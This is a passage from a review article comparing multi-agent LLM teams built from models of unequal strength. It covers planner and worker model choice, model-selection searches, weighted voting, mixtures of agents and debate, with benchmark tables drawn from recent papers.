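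Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agents that Matter*, started with teams running on GPT-5.4 and switched their members one by one to GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model. On WorkBench, a set of office tasks, switching one to three members raised the success rate by 1.5 to 6.5 points. On the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, the score rose from about 64% to 68.25% after one switch, but fell to 57.75% after four.

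These are favourable cases, because the researchers started with the members whose replacement had looked best on separate tasks. The results show that a well-chosen member can run on a generally weaker model without loss, but they don't show that a randomly chosen one can. The replacements also didn't save computation, as the teams used 19 to 73% more tokens on WorkBench.

Whether a replacement counts as weaker can also depend on the goal. In a medical team that Lu and colleagues examined, switching the specialist to another model slightly lowered diagnostic accuracy but raised the score for ethical reasoning by 0.06. The weak tester in the Snake team likewise made one measure worse and another better.

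Replacing a team's weakest model with a stronger one can initially lower the team's score. *TeamTR* (2026) trained three small Qwen models as a team, then replaced the smallest with a larger, newer model. The team's score on AIME24, a set of competition math problems, immediately fell by 18%, then recovered gradually with more training. Final results were best when the new model was adapted to the team's way of communicating before training resumed. Models that have never trained together may not have this problem, but their prompts can still suit one model better than another.

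### One strong role in a weak team

In *Evolve Together, Fall into Place*, Hwang, Choi and Lee (2026) instead strengthened one role in an otherwise weak team. They mainly studied teams that revise their own prompts and memories, but the table gives each team's scores before any revision. GAIA contains questions that require web searches, LoCoBench requires work on large programs, and the answers in OfficeQA Pro are numbers from long documents.

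| Task and model family | All weak | One strong role | All strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA, Qwen | 21.7% | 48.3% | 45.0% |
| GAIA, Gemma | 20.0% | 35.8% | 58.3% |
| LoCoBench, Qwen | 52.9% | 80.5% | 63.0% |
| LoCoBench, Mistral | 68.0% | 78.5% | 55.2% |
| OfficeQA Pro, Qwen | 1.1% | 17.2% | 33.9% |

In every row, the team with a strong model in one role and weak models in the others scored well above the all-weak team. In three of the five rows, it also beat the all-strong team.

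Time limits explain much of that last result. Each team had 15 minutes per task, and running out of time counted as failure. With Qwen models on LoCoBench, the all-strong team ran out of time in 23.2% of sessions and the mixed team in 5.4%. Among the sessions that finished, the mixed team succeeded 85% of the time and the all-strong team 82%, which narrows the gap from 17.5 points to about three. The researchers warn that shared computing hardware may have slowed the busier teams.

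The weak members hurt the team far more when they ran on a model with only 2 billion parameters. On GAIA, that model scored 16.7% alone, but a team that used it in every role except a strong web searcher scored 3.3%. When the small model was in charge of the team, it failed to submit any answer in 61 of 120 sessions. The team therefore did worse than its weakest member did alone, while the barrel image implies that a team does as well as its weakest member.

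### The minimum model or the product model?

Taken literally, the saying that a team is only as strong as its weakest link is wrong for these teams if "weakest" means the least capable AI model. The more important question is which model of team performance fits when a member's strength means how well it does its own job.

The Snake experiment favours the product model, though it covers only a few teams. The FinanceBench results can't distinguish between the two models, because a better planner produced no gain to multiply. In the most useful later test, Hwang and colleagues strengthened different sets of roles in the GAIA team. The table's predictions for the larger sets are the product of the gains from strengthening each role alone.

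| Roles on the strong model | Measured | Product model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.7% | |
| Answer writer | 25.0% | |
| Planner | 28.3% | |
| Web searcher | 48.3% | |
| Web searcher and planner | 52.5% | 63.0% |
| Web searcher, planner and answer writer | 51.7% | 72.6% |

The product model's predictions are 10 and 21 points too high. The minimum model fits these results better, with the web searcher as the weakest agent. Strengthening only the other agents helps little, and once the web searcher is strong, there is little left to gain. However, the all-weak score varied by about five points between runs, and that uncertainty is larger in the predictions, so the product model's overshoot is suggestive but not conclusive.

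The two experiments may disagree because their tasks differ. Every Snake team wrote the same game, so there was no mix of easy and hard problems to make its members fail together. GAIA's questions vary in difficulty, so its agents probably fail on many of the same ones, which brings a team closer to the minimum model. The strong model alone scored 51.7%, almost exactly where the strengthened teams levelled off.

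On balance, the product model is the better starting assumption, because in the one experiment that weakened several members step by step, the effects of their weaknesses added up. It probably exaggerates the benefit of strengthening a second or third member when a pipeline handles problems of mixed difficulty. Neither model accounts for a better member lowering the score, as happened on FinanceBench when a stronger planner was paired with the weak worker.

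## Which role needs the strongest model

Developers often give the planner the strongest model they can afford and run the workers on cheaper ones. The planner makes few decisions, but every worker depends on them, and using small models for the workers can save a lot of money. This practice assumes that a weak model does little harm as a worker. In the Snake experiment, that assumption was badly wrong for the engineer but mostly held for the tester.

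### Evidence for a strong planner

In *PEAR*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested planner-worker teams on 84 tasks such as paying a bill, booking a hotel or posting a summary to a Slack channel. They mainly studied attacks on these teams, but also measured how many tasks each team completed without an attack. The table shows three pairs of models for which they tried all four planner-worker combinations.

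| Stronger and weaker model | Both strong | Weak worker | Weak planner | Both weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 nano | 70.2% | 71.8% | 48.7% | 57.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 64.4% | 40.8% | 33.8% | 29.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3 | 79.0% | 75.0% | 78.1% | 76.2% |

With the GPT-5 models, a weak worker did not lower the score, but a weak planner lowered it by more than 21 points. Giving the all-weak team a better worker lowered its score by nine points. On FinanceBench, a better planner lowered the score, so upgrading either role can make the results worse.

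The other two rows support the practice less well. With the Gemini models, using the weak model as planner lowered the score by 31 points, but using it as worker lowered the score by 24, which is also a large drop. With the DeepSeek models, neither role made a clear difference, perhaps because the two models are about equally good at these tasks.

The design of the *PEAR* teams also makes the planner more important than it would be elsewhere. The planner must write out every tool call with its arguments, and the worker is told to carry out the steps exactly in order. The worker therefore has little to decide and few chances to repair a bad plan. In the Snake team, by contrast, the engineer received a design and still had to write all the code.

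The information given to the planner matters as well as the model it runs on. In a separate test, Dong and colleagues gave agents a record of the earlier steps in the same task. With GPT-5 as planner and GPT-5 nano as worker, the pair completed 75.1% of tasks without a record, 85.8% when only the planner had one, and 86.6% when both did.

### Better thinking or a bigger planner?

The most striking result in favour of small workers comes from *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (Żywot, Chen and colleagues, 2026). A planner assigned work to a web searcher, a programmer and a file reader, all running on Qwen3 models. On 165 GAIA questions, a planner with 8 billion parameters scored 23.0% with either 1.7-billion or 8-billion-parameter workers, and 23.6%, or one more correct answer, with 32-billion-parameter workers.

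This held only when the planner used its thinking mode, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it acts. With thinking mode off, the same planner scored 7.9%, 12.7% and 13.3% with the three worker sizes.

The researchers also used the 8-billion-parameter model in every role and turned thinking on for one role at a time. This is close to the control missing from the WORC experiments, because it compares the effect of extra computation on different agents that all run the same model.

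| Agents that think | GAIA | GPQA | AIME | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.7% | 42.4% | 20.0% | 11.0% |
| Workers only | 15.8% | 41.9% | 25.0% | 14.0% |
| Planner only | 23.0% | 58.6% | 55.0% | 14.0% |
| All | 24.8% | 58.6% | 55.0% | 15.0% |

Thinking helped far more in the planner than in the workers on three of the four benchmarks. On MuSiQue, whose questions require facts from several documents, it helped equally in either role. Thinking added an average of 0.6 seconds per question in the planner, compared with 6.1 seconds in the workers. A planner that thought first made fewer than half as many calls to the workers, and the time this saved offset most of the time spent thinking.

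On AIME and GPQA, though, part of the gain came from the planner doing the work itself. Its calls to the workers fell to zero on AIME and from 72 to 5 on GPQA, so these results provide little evidence about how good the workers need to be.

Żywot and colleagues conclude that the planner's capacity limits such teams. Their results support the narrower claim that the planner needs to use thinking, and give little sign that it needs to be larger. When all agents used thinking, an 8-billion-parameter planner with workers of the same size scored 24.8% on GAIA. A planner four times as large scored between 21.2% and 23.6%, depending on the workers.

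The workers' jobs still mattered. Without the web searcher, the score on GAIA fell from 23.0% to 13.3%, and without the file reader it fell to 16.4%. But a 1.7-billion-parameter model could apparently do these jobs about as well as one with 32 billion.

That seems to contradict Hwang and colleagues' GAIA experiment, in which a stronger web searcher more than doubled the team's score and a stronger planner helped only a little. One likely reason is that each worker in the Qwen3 team only received a short instruction and replied once, while the planner decided what to search for next. A web searcher that has to plan its own searches, judge the sources and decide when to stop would benefit more from a strong model. With only 165 questions, the Qwen3 experiment could also have been too small to detect a difference of several points between the workers.

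### A strong checker over small workers

*Dr. MAS* (Feng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared a team running entirely on a 7-billion-parameter model with one that used this model only for the verifier and a 3-billion-parameter model for the search and answer agents. The verifier plans as well as checks, because it decides whether the team has enough evidence, sends the search agent for more and finally calls the answer agent.

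On 51,700 test questions, the mixed team performed almost as well as the all-7B team, cost 41.8% less and took 31.6% less time. The small model cost a fifth as much per token as the large one. If the total number of tokens stayed about the same, the two small agents must have handled roughly half of them.

It isn't clear that the verifier was the right place for the strong model, because Feng and colleagues did not report results for a small verifier with larger workers. In their main experiments, an all-7B team averaged 43.8% and an all-3B team averaged 36.9%, so model size mattered in at least one role, though the all-3B team used a different small model. All the agents had also trained together on this kind of task, so a developer who puts a 3-billion-parameter model without that training into the same role may lose more performance.

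### When the strongest model is the worst planner

The clearest evidence against the practice comes from *AgentOpt v0.1 Technical Report* (Hua, Karne and colleagues, 2026), which describes a program for choosing the models in a pipeline. The researchers tested every pairing of planner and solver from nine models on 199 HotpotQA questions. The planner was supposed to pass each question to the solver, which could use search tools.

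Claude Opus 4.6 was the strongest of the nine models. With Opus as both planner and solver, the pair scored 31.71%. When Ministral 3 8B, one of the smallest and cheapest models, replaced Opus as planner only, the score rose to 74.27%, the best of all 81 pairs.

Opus failed as a planner because it usually answered from memory instead of delegating, so the solver didn't run and the team didn't search for the documents. In seven of the nine pairs with Opus as planner, the logs record no calls to the solver. The choice of solver therefore made almost no difference, and all nine pairs scored between 31.7% and 32.0%. The pairs are also not independent tests of Opus, because AgentOpt stores each model's replies and reuses them when a request is repeated, so the pairs probably share most of the planner's answers.

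The Qwen3 planner did something similar on AIME and GPQA, where its scores rose. A planner that skips the workers can do well on a mathematics problem because the problem contains everything needed to solve it. On HotpotQA, the missing documents hurt performance. Training can also produce this behaviour. When Feng and colleagues trained their all-7B team with a standard method, the team learned to stop calling the search agent and averaged only 28.0%.

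### Would a different prompt remove the effect?

Hua and colleagues did not try a second planner prompt, so their experiment can't separate the model's effect from that of its instructions. A developer could tell Opus never to answer directly. Sending every planner's output to the solver automatically, as AgentChain does with its fixed order, would be more reliable because Opus could not skip the solver.

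Either change would probably remove most of the 43-point gap. With Opus as solver, five quite different planners scored between 70.0% and 74.3%, which suggests that planning these questions is easy once the planner delegates. If Opus also delegated as planner, it would probably score in the same range. It would no longer lower the score, but it would still cost much more than Ministral and add little.

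Answer format may also have contributed to the gap. HotpotQA scores an answer by comparing it with a short reference answer, such as a name. A planner isn't supposed to answer the question, so its prompt may not have asked for short answers. If Opus wrote full sentences, some of its correct answers would have scored badly. The report doesn't give enough detail to check this.

The exact ranking at the top of the table means little. The four best planners for Opus scored within 2.2 points of one another, and with 199 questions, each score has a standard error of about three points. The highest of 81 noisy scores also tends to be inflated by luck. The results show that several weak models worked well as planners here, but not that Ministral is the best of them.

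A developer who cares about cost may prefer Qwen3 Next 80B as planner and gpt-oss-120b as solver over the winning pair. This combination scored 71.8%, and its test runs cost $0.13 in total. The winning pair scored 2.4 points higher, and its runs cost $2.64.

### General ability and fitness for a role

A model's general ability is how well it does across many tasks on its own. Its fitness for a role is how well the team does when the model fills that role with a particular prompt and teammates. The AgentOpt experiments let us compare the two for nine models.

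The first column of the table gives each model's score when it answered GPQA's science questions alone. The other columns average the published scores of the pairs. The solver column leaves out the pairs with Opus as planner because their solvers hardly ran. On MathQA, a set of math questions, one model answered and another acted as critic, with up to three retries.

| Model | GPQA, alone | HotpotQA, as planner | HotpotQA, as solver | MathQA, as answerer |
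|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.7% | 31.9% | 65.8% | 97.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 72.7% | 59.5% | 58.9% | 75.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 68.2% | 62.6% | 62.6% | 93.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 59.6% | 38.5% | 40.0% | 93.4% |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 51.0% | 60.3% | 62.1% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 50.0% | 52.6% | 60.8% | 94.1% |
| Qwen3 32B | 47.0% | 59.1% | 52.4% | 85.9% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 36.9% | 61.0% | 59.6% | 86.8% |
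| Claude 3 Haiku | 34.8% | 62.8% | 51.3% | 71.7% |

Claude 3 Haiku scored lowest on GPQA but was the best planner on average. Opus scored highest on GPQA and was the best solver and answerer, but it was the worst planner. Kimi K2.5 scored nearly as high as Opus on GPQA, yet as a MathQA answerer it was 19 points behind gpt-oss-20b, which scored much lower on GPQA.

How well a model performs in a role can also depend on its teammate. As solver, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 26.6% with Qwen3 32B as planner and 64.1% with gpt-oss-120b. The researchers don't explain the difference. Perhaps gpt-oss-120b answered many of the questions itself while planning, since scores with it as planner hardly changed with the solver.

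The model that is weakest in general therefore need not be the bottleneck. A team that uses Ministral in both roles scores 64.9% on HotpotQA. Replacing the solver with Opus raises the score by 9.4 points, but replacing the planner with Opus lowers it by 32.9 points. The solver is the bottleneck, even though both agents run on the same model. In a team with Claude 3 Haiku as planner and Opus as solver, upgrading the planner because it runs on the weaker model would lower the score by more than 41 points.

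This also limits what a method like WORC could do in a mixed team, where the best fix for a weak agent may be a different model, though not always a stronger one.

### How much the checker matters

On MathQA, a weak critic did almost no harm when the answerer was strong. With Opus answering, scores across the nine critics ranged from 95.95% to 98.84%, and much of that 2.9-point difference could be chance. With Claude 3 Haiku answering, scores ranged from 54.4% when Haiku was also the critic to 89.7% when Opus was. A critic can only help when there are mistakes to catch, so it can be the bottleneck when the answerer is weak.

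The scores for Opus may be too high. If they covered all 200 questions, each question would count for half a percentage point, and no team could score 98.84%. That score is only possible with 173 questions or fewer. Across all the pairs, the search recorded 14,961 runs instead of 16,200. If runs on hard questions were more likely to be missing, the remaining runs would overstate the model's accuracy.

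Stronger critics weren't always better, either. With Kimi K2.5 answering, the team scored 80.4% with Claude 3 Haiku as critic and 73.3% with Opus. The difference is small enough to be chance, but it could also mean that a demanding critic sometimes leads the answering model to change a correct answer that a lenient critic would approve.

If a team has one strong model and one weak one, these results favour letting the strong model answer. Opus answering with Claude 3 Haiku as critic scored 95.95%. Swapping the roles lowered the score to 89.66% but also cut the cost from $5.37 to $2.26, so it could still be sensible for a team with a tight budget.

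### When a weak draft helps a strong reviser

In another common arrangement, a weak model writes a draft and a strong one revises it. A plausible but wrong draft can lead the reviser to accept a mistake it would not have made alone, even though it can replace the whole answer.

Suppose the weak model's draft is right on half of the questions. Working alone, the strong model would solve 95% of that half and 65% of the other, or 80% overall. The weak model mostly gets easy questions right, so its correct drafts can add very little. Even if they raised the strong model's success on that half to 100%, the overall score would rise by only 2.5 points. Wrong drafts would cancel that gain if they lowered its success on the other half from 65% to 60%.

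In general, if the draft is right with probability d, it helps when

d × (gain from a right draft) > (1 − d) × (loss from a wrong draft).

Here the gain and the loss are changes in the strong model's success rate on the two groups of questions. The loss can be negative, because a wrong draft may still be useful. For example, a program with one bug may have the right structure and be easier to repair than to rewrite. But a wrong draft for a multiple-choice question offers little except a wrong letter and an argument for it.

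A developer can measure how much a draft helps the strong model by giving it the same questions with and without the draft. Comparing the revised answer only with the draft would be misleading, since most of the improvement may come from the strong model solving the question again.

### Searching without trying every combination

If models have no fixed ranking, a developer has to test them in combination, and the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of roles. Nine models can fill two roles in 81 ways and four roles in 6,561. Testing every pair on all the questions cost Hua and colleagues $51.90 on HotpotQA and $123.87 on MathQA.

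Their most successful shortcut is a bandit method, named after slot machines ("one-armed bandits") whose payouts a gambler has to learn by playing. The program tests each combination on a few questions and then keeps choosing which one to test further. It picks the combination with the highest value of

average score so far + √(a/n),

where n is the number of questions the combination has already tried and a is a constant that controls how much the program explores. The second term is large for combinations with few tests, so an unlucky start doesn't rule them out.

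Suppose a is 1. One pair has averaged 0.74 over 40 questions, which gives it a value of 0.90. Another has averaged 0.70 over only 10 questions, which gives it a value of 1.02, so the program tests it next. If its average stays at 0.70, its value soon drops below the first pair's.

The researchers stopped the search after it had used a fifth of all possible tests. The combination it chose averaged 73.5% on HotpotQA, compared with 74.3% for the best combination, and 98.4% on MathQA, compared with 98.8%. Across four benchmarks, the method saved 62 to 76% of the cost of running every test. The savings were below 80% because the search tested good combinations more, and those often included expensive models.

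Testing about a quarter of the pairs at random and keeping the best one is much simpler than the bandit method, and it did nearly as well on the larger searches. It scored 72.3% on HotpotQA and 98.2% on MathQA for about the same cost. Many of the pairs were good, so a random sample usually included one of them. The bandit method had a bigger advantage when there were only nine options, and probably would in a search where few combinations work.

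Asking a strong language model to recommend a combination was cheap but unreliable. It worked on GPQA, where the strongest model is the best choice. On HotpotQA, the recommended pairs averaged only 34.1%, close to the scores of pairs with Opus as planner.

Changing one role at a time can also miss the best pair. A search that did this, with several random starting points, found the best HotpotQA pair in only 52% of its runs, though the pairs it settled on were nearly as good on average. When Opus is the planner, changing the solver makes no difference, so those comparisons don't show that Opus would be an excellent solver under another planner.

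### Choosing prompts and models together

AgentOpt keeps the prompts fixed, which is a serious limitation if the Opus result depends on the prompt. *Not Every Agent Needs the Strongest Model* (Cai, Xian and colleagues, October 2026) describes UniMASO, a method that chooses both the prompt and the model for each agent. It proposes new pairs of prompt and model for each agent and runs the affected part of the team. A language model then compares the new and old versions of the agent's own output, the outputs of the agents that depend on it, and the final answer.

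These comparisons produce a preference score U between 0 and 1, where 0.5 means no preference. UniMASO considers a candidate further only if

U × η^(−0.2) > 0.5,

where η is the team's cost with the candidate divided by its cost without it. A candidate with a score of 0.55 that doubles the cost gets 0.48 and drops out. One with a score of 0.45 that halves the cost gets 0.52 and stays in. After testing the agents one by one, the method coordinates the changes across the team and repeats the process, three rounds in all.

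Cai and colleagues tested UniMASO on a team of three specialists and a summariser, with five models to choose from. Its mixed team averaged 70.40% over five benchmarks, compared with 69.79% for the best team that used one model in every role, DeepSeek-V4-Pro with tuned prompts. The mixed team cost 85.2% less to run.

UniMASO's lower cost is a more important result than its 0.61-point gain, which comes almost entirely from one mathematics benchmark where it led by 4.3 points. It scored lower on GPQA. But much of the saving comes from replacing a very expensive team, since a single DeepSeek-V4-Pro agent with a tuned prompt reached 68.25% for about the same cost as UniMASO.

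UniMASO's model choices fit the idea that demanding roles need stronger models. For roles that involved reasoning or checking, it chose one of two mid-priced models, Qwen3.5-27B or DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 78.8% of the time. For roles that involved processing and summarising information, it chose one of those two 47.8% of the time, and the most common choice was the small Qwen3.5-9B.

To test whether the joint search was necessary, the researchers also tuned the prompts first and then chose the models. The average fell to 66.39%, and the cost of running the team doubled. They suggest that a prompt written for one model may not suit its replacement, which could plausibly explain what happened with Opus too. But the two-step version did slightly worse than a cheaper team that used Qwen3.5-27B in every role with the original prompts. A competent two-step search should at least have found that team,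 so this comparison probably exaggerates the advantage of choosing prompts and models together.

The search drew its sample problems, without their answers, from the test questions, which could have inflated the scores. The effect seems small. When UniMASO tuned the team on a different set of mathematics problems, the team's score on the original benchmark fell from 82.4% to 81.3%, still above the all-DeepSeek-V4-Pro team's 78.1%.

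## Whether voting and debate cancel out weak agents

When agents divide a task, a weak one can pass bad work to the others. In voting and debate, every agent answers the whole question, so one can be right even when another is wrong. The third premise of the weak-link argument is that weak agents still harm such teams. Testing this requires teams whose members differ in ability. Bian and colleagues ran all the agents in a team on the same model, so WORC's lead over majority voting doesn't settle whether the premise holds.

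### Two votes

Suppose three agents answer a yes-or-no question and make mistakes independently. Two are right 90% of the time and the third 60%. The majority is right with probability

0.9 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.918.

The first term covers the cases where both strong agents are right, and the second covers the cases where they disagree and the weak agent sides with the right one. The team is right 91.8% of the time, more often than its best member. The weak agent's vote matters only when the other two disagree, so it helps as long as it is right more than half the time.

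Now suppose that two of the three agents are right only 60% of the time. The majority is right with probability

0.9 × (1 − 0.4 × 0.4) + 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.792.

The vote is almost 11 points less accurate than the strong agent alone. The two weak agents outvote a correct answer from the strong agent on 14.4% of all questions and correct a wrong one on only 3.6%. Each weak agent would have to be right more than 75% of the time for the vote to beat the strong agent.

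If the two weak agents always make the same mistakes, they win every vote and the team's accuracy falls to 60%. On questions with many possible answers, though, agents may rarely give the same wrong answer. If they never do, and the team uses the strong agent's answer whenever all three disagree, its accuracy is 93.6%.

In these votes, unlike in a chain, equal improvements help the team most when made to a strong agent. An agent's vote matters only when the other two disagree, so a one-point gain in its accuracy raises the team's accuracy by one point times the probability that they disagree. In the first vote, the team gains 0.42 points if a strong agent improves by one point and 0.18 if the weak one does. In the second, it gains 0.48 points from the strong agent and 0.42 from a weak one. However, weak agents have more room to improve. Halving one weak agent's errors raises the second team's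 accuracy to 87.6%, while halving the strong agent's errors raises it to 81.6%.

### Giving reliable agents more weight

A weighted vote avoids the loss in the second team. If yes and no are equally likely beforehand, a vote from an agent with accuracy p multiplies the odds of its answer by p/(1 − p). That factor is 9 for the strong agent and 1.5 for each weak one. When the strong agent answers yes and both weak agents answer no, the odds favour yes by 9 to 2.25, or 4 to 1.

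Taking logarithms turns these factors into weights that the team can add up:

w = ln(p / (1 − p)).

The strong agent's weight is 2.20 and each weak agent's is 0.41. The two weak agents can no longer outvote the strong agent, so the team is right 90% of the time. Six such weak agents would all have to agree to overrule it. The weights don't change the first team's result, which stays at 91.8%.

*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) shows that this rule makes the fewest errors when the agents' mistakes are independent. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) proves that a plain majority is optimal when all agents are equally accurate. To set the weights, a developer must know how accurate each agent is on the kind of question being asked and whether the agents' mistakes are independent. Rough accuracy estimates are often enough. In the second team, for example, any estimate that gives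 the strong agent more weight than the other two combined has the same effect.

With real models, weighting the votes recovers most of the accuracy that a plain vote loses. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues, 2026) combined nine small models on 1,560 questions. The best model alone scored 75.0%, and a plain vote of all nine scored 63.0%. Weights based on questions with known answers raised the vote's score to 73.0%.

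The researchers also estimated the weights without known answers. Their program infers the likely answers from the votes, estimates each model's accuracy against them, adjusts the weights and repeats until the estimates stop changing. This scored 72.3%, nearly as much as with known answers. The score rose to 76.9% when the program used how often each answer appeared in eight samples from each model instead of a single vote. The models agreed on wrong answers more often than independent models would, which may be why weighted single votes still fell short of the best model.

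### More answers from the best model

A team can also merge its members' answers. In a mixture of agents, several models each write a response and another model, the aggregator, combines them. *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reported that a mixture of open models scored 65.1% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of following instructions, compared with 57.5% for GPT-4o.

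*Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a mixture needs different models by comparing it with Self-MoA, which gives the aggregator six responses from the single best model. In the paper's tests on AlpacaEval 2.0, Self-MoA scored 65.7% and a mixture of six models scored 59.1%. The best model alone scored 53.1%, and the other five scored between 25.4% and 43.9%. The mixture therefore outscored its best member, but the weaker models' responses took the place of better ones.

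Self-MoA also led by an average of 3.8 points on general knowledge, programming and mathematics when Li and colleagues used the best model for each subject to write and combine the responses. When they instead used the best all-round model for every response, Self-MoA averaged 59.7%, slightly below the best mixture's 60.0%. Its advantage in that test depended on knowing which model to use for each subject.

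### How good the selector has to be

Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev (2026), in *When Agents Disagree*, propose that mixing models helps only if the team is good enough at choosing among their answers. Let M be the average quality of the members' answers, and O the average quality of the best answer in each set. The team's quality is then

Q = s × O + (1 − s) × M,

where s is 0 for a selector that picks at random and 1 for one that always picks the best answer. If the team's best member has average quality b, the team beats it when s exceeds the threshold

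s* = (b − M) / (O − M).

In the first vote above, M is 0.8 and O is 0.996, so the threshold is 0.51. The plain majority's s is 0.60, which is above the threshold. In the second vote, the extra weak agent lowers M to 0.7 and hardly changes O. This raises the threshold to 0.70, and the majority's s of 0.32 is well below it.

The formula assumes that repeated answers from the best model are all equally good, so a selector gains nothing by choosing among them. Li and colleagues' results contradict this, at least when a model combines the answers. A mixed team may therefore have to meet a higher threshold than s*.

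Maryanskyy and colleagues tested the idea on 42 open-ended tasks, including coding, ethics and summarising. They compared each team's output with a single answer from Claude Opus, so a win rate of 0.5 means no improvement. The three judges that selected outputs also scored them, which favours the teams with judges. The last column therefore gives the scores from two judges that did not select outputs.

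| Team | Method | Win rate | Independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro | judges select | 0.810 | 0.611 |
| Three copies of Opus | judges select | 0.512 | 0.500 |
| Opus, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro | agents vote for the best answer | 0.496 | 0.506 |
| Opus, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet merges the answers | 0.179 | 0.312 |
| Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Haiku | judges select | 0.929 | 0.726 |

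The order of the results stays mostly the same when the judges change, but the first team's advantage shrinks by almost two thirds. Voting made poor use of the variety in that team's answers. Merging did even worse, perhaps because Sonnet, a less capable model than Opus, wrote the final text. By contrast, Li and colleagues' mixture had beaten its best member by merging answers.

In the last row, the team with the weaker Haiku unexpectedly did best. But Haiku replaced GPT-5.4, so the improvement could come from losing GPT-5.4 rather than from adding a weak model. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison and call it exploratory.

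### Correct answers lost in debate

In a debate, a weak agent can also talk a strong one out of a correct answer. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, tested teams of three on everyday knowledge (CommonsenseQA), academic subjects (MMLU) and school mathematics (GSM8K). From strongest to weakest, the models were GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. The table shows the accuracy of a majority vote before and after two rounds of debate.

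| Team | CommonsenseQA | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT alone | 74.8% | 82.6% | 93.2% |
| Two GPT, one Mistral | 74.6% → 72.4% | 82.8% → 80.8% | 93.4% → 93.0% |
| One GPT, two Mistral | 62.4% → 59.4% | 65.8% → 58.8% | 90.2% → 87.8% |
| One GPT, two Llama | 66.2% → 64.4% | 65.0% → 68.0% | 88.4% → 92.8% |
| Three Llama | 63.0% → 58.6% | 61.6% → 57.8% | 87.6% → 84.2% |
| Two Llama, one Mistral | 58.2% → 50.2% | 51.8% → 43.6% | 82.6% → 75.8% |

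Before debate, the voting results roughly matched the arithmetic. Two copies of GPT with one Mistral scored about the same as GPT alone, which is expected if the two copies share most of their mistakes. With two Mistrals, the vote scored well below GPT alone.

Debate then lowered accuracy in most of these teams, even where the stronger model had the majority. The losses for two GPTs and one Mistral were small enough to be due to chance. Two Llamas with one Mistral lost about 7 to 8 points on every benchmark, roughly twice as much as three Llamas did. The Mistral agent probably increased the losses, but debate also lowered accuracy in the all-Llama team.

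Agents switched from correct to wrong answers more often than from wrong to correct ones. A correct agent was most likely to abandon its answer when no teammate agreed with it. Wynn and colleagues tried a prompt that promised a payoff for correct answers, but it didn't clearly reduce the switches to wrong answers.

Newer small models seem to handle debate better. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) ran debates in 80 teams of three different models. Across its experiments, agents corrected a wrong answer in 7.6% of cases and abandoned a correct one in 4.0%. But the mixed teams scored 1.04 points lower than a majority vote over nine answers that the same models gave without discussion. Neither method removed the effect of weak members. Debating teams averaged 93.7% when all three models were strong, 87.0% when all were middling and 75.6% when all were weak, and majority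 voting ranked the teams in the same order.

A debate between different models may usually do no better than its strongest model. In *M3MAD-Bench* (2026), same-model teams averaged between 29.3% and 62.6% on one set of tests, depending on the model. A mixed team averaged 61.9%, so debate cancelled most of the weak models' effect but did not beat the best same-model team.

### Teams that overrule their expert

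A team with one strong member can fail because it doesn't know which member that is, or because it knows but doesn't defer to that member. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) separated these two causes by telling some teams who the expert was.

In one exercise, four agents ranked 15 items by their usefulness after a crash on the Moon. One agent, the expert, had NASA's reasons for the official ranking. A ranking's error was the total number of places its items were from their official positions. The expert's error averaged 15.0 when it worked alone. The team's error was 25.1 when nobody named the expert and 25.4 when the researchers did. When all four agents had NASA's reasons, the team's error was 16.2, so discussion by itself did little harm.

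The teams failed to defer to the expert. In transcripts, the other agents proposed compromises, such as moving an item halfway between the expert's position and their own. Teams that did this more often had larger errors, and the loss grew with team size. In a separate test, prompting agents to copy the expert exactly reduced the error from 23.2 to 16.8, still higher than the expert's 13.6.

Agents can easily compromise on a ranking by averaging positions. The result is less clear on benchmarks with a single correct answer. The table shows results for teams of four different models on 100 questions from each benchmark. SimpleQA contains short factual questions, and HLE (Humanity's Last Exam) contains very difficult academic ones.

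| Benchmark | Best member | Vote without discussion | Discussion | Discussion, expert named | At least one member right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro | 86.5% | 83.0% | 86.0% | 86.0% | 91.8% |
| GPQA | 78.0% | 73.0% | 76.0% | 83.0% | 88.8% |
| SimpleQA | 52.0% | 44.0% | 51.0% | 60.0% | 62.3% |
| HLE | 29.0% | 14.0% | 28.0% | 36.0% | 47.5% |
| MATH-500 | 73.5% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 75.0% | 79.0% |

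Pappu and colleagues report losses of 6.3% to 41.1%, but these are relative to the scores in the last column, which a team could reach only with a perfect selector. Compared with their best member, the teams lost 0.5 to 2 points on four benchmarks and 10.5 points on MATH-500.

Discussion also did better than voting on all five. On HLE, three members scored 15% or less alone and pulled the vote down to 14%, but discussion brought the team to within a point of its best member, GPT-5. The large loss on MATH-500 came from a team of only older models, including GPT-4o mini and GPT-3.5 Turbo. This loss and the debates between GPT-4o mini, Llama and Mistral suggest that older models are worse at recognising a correct minority answer, although the tasks differed too.

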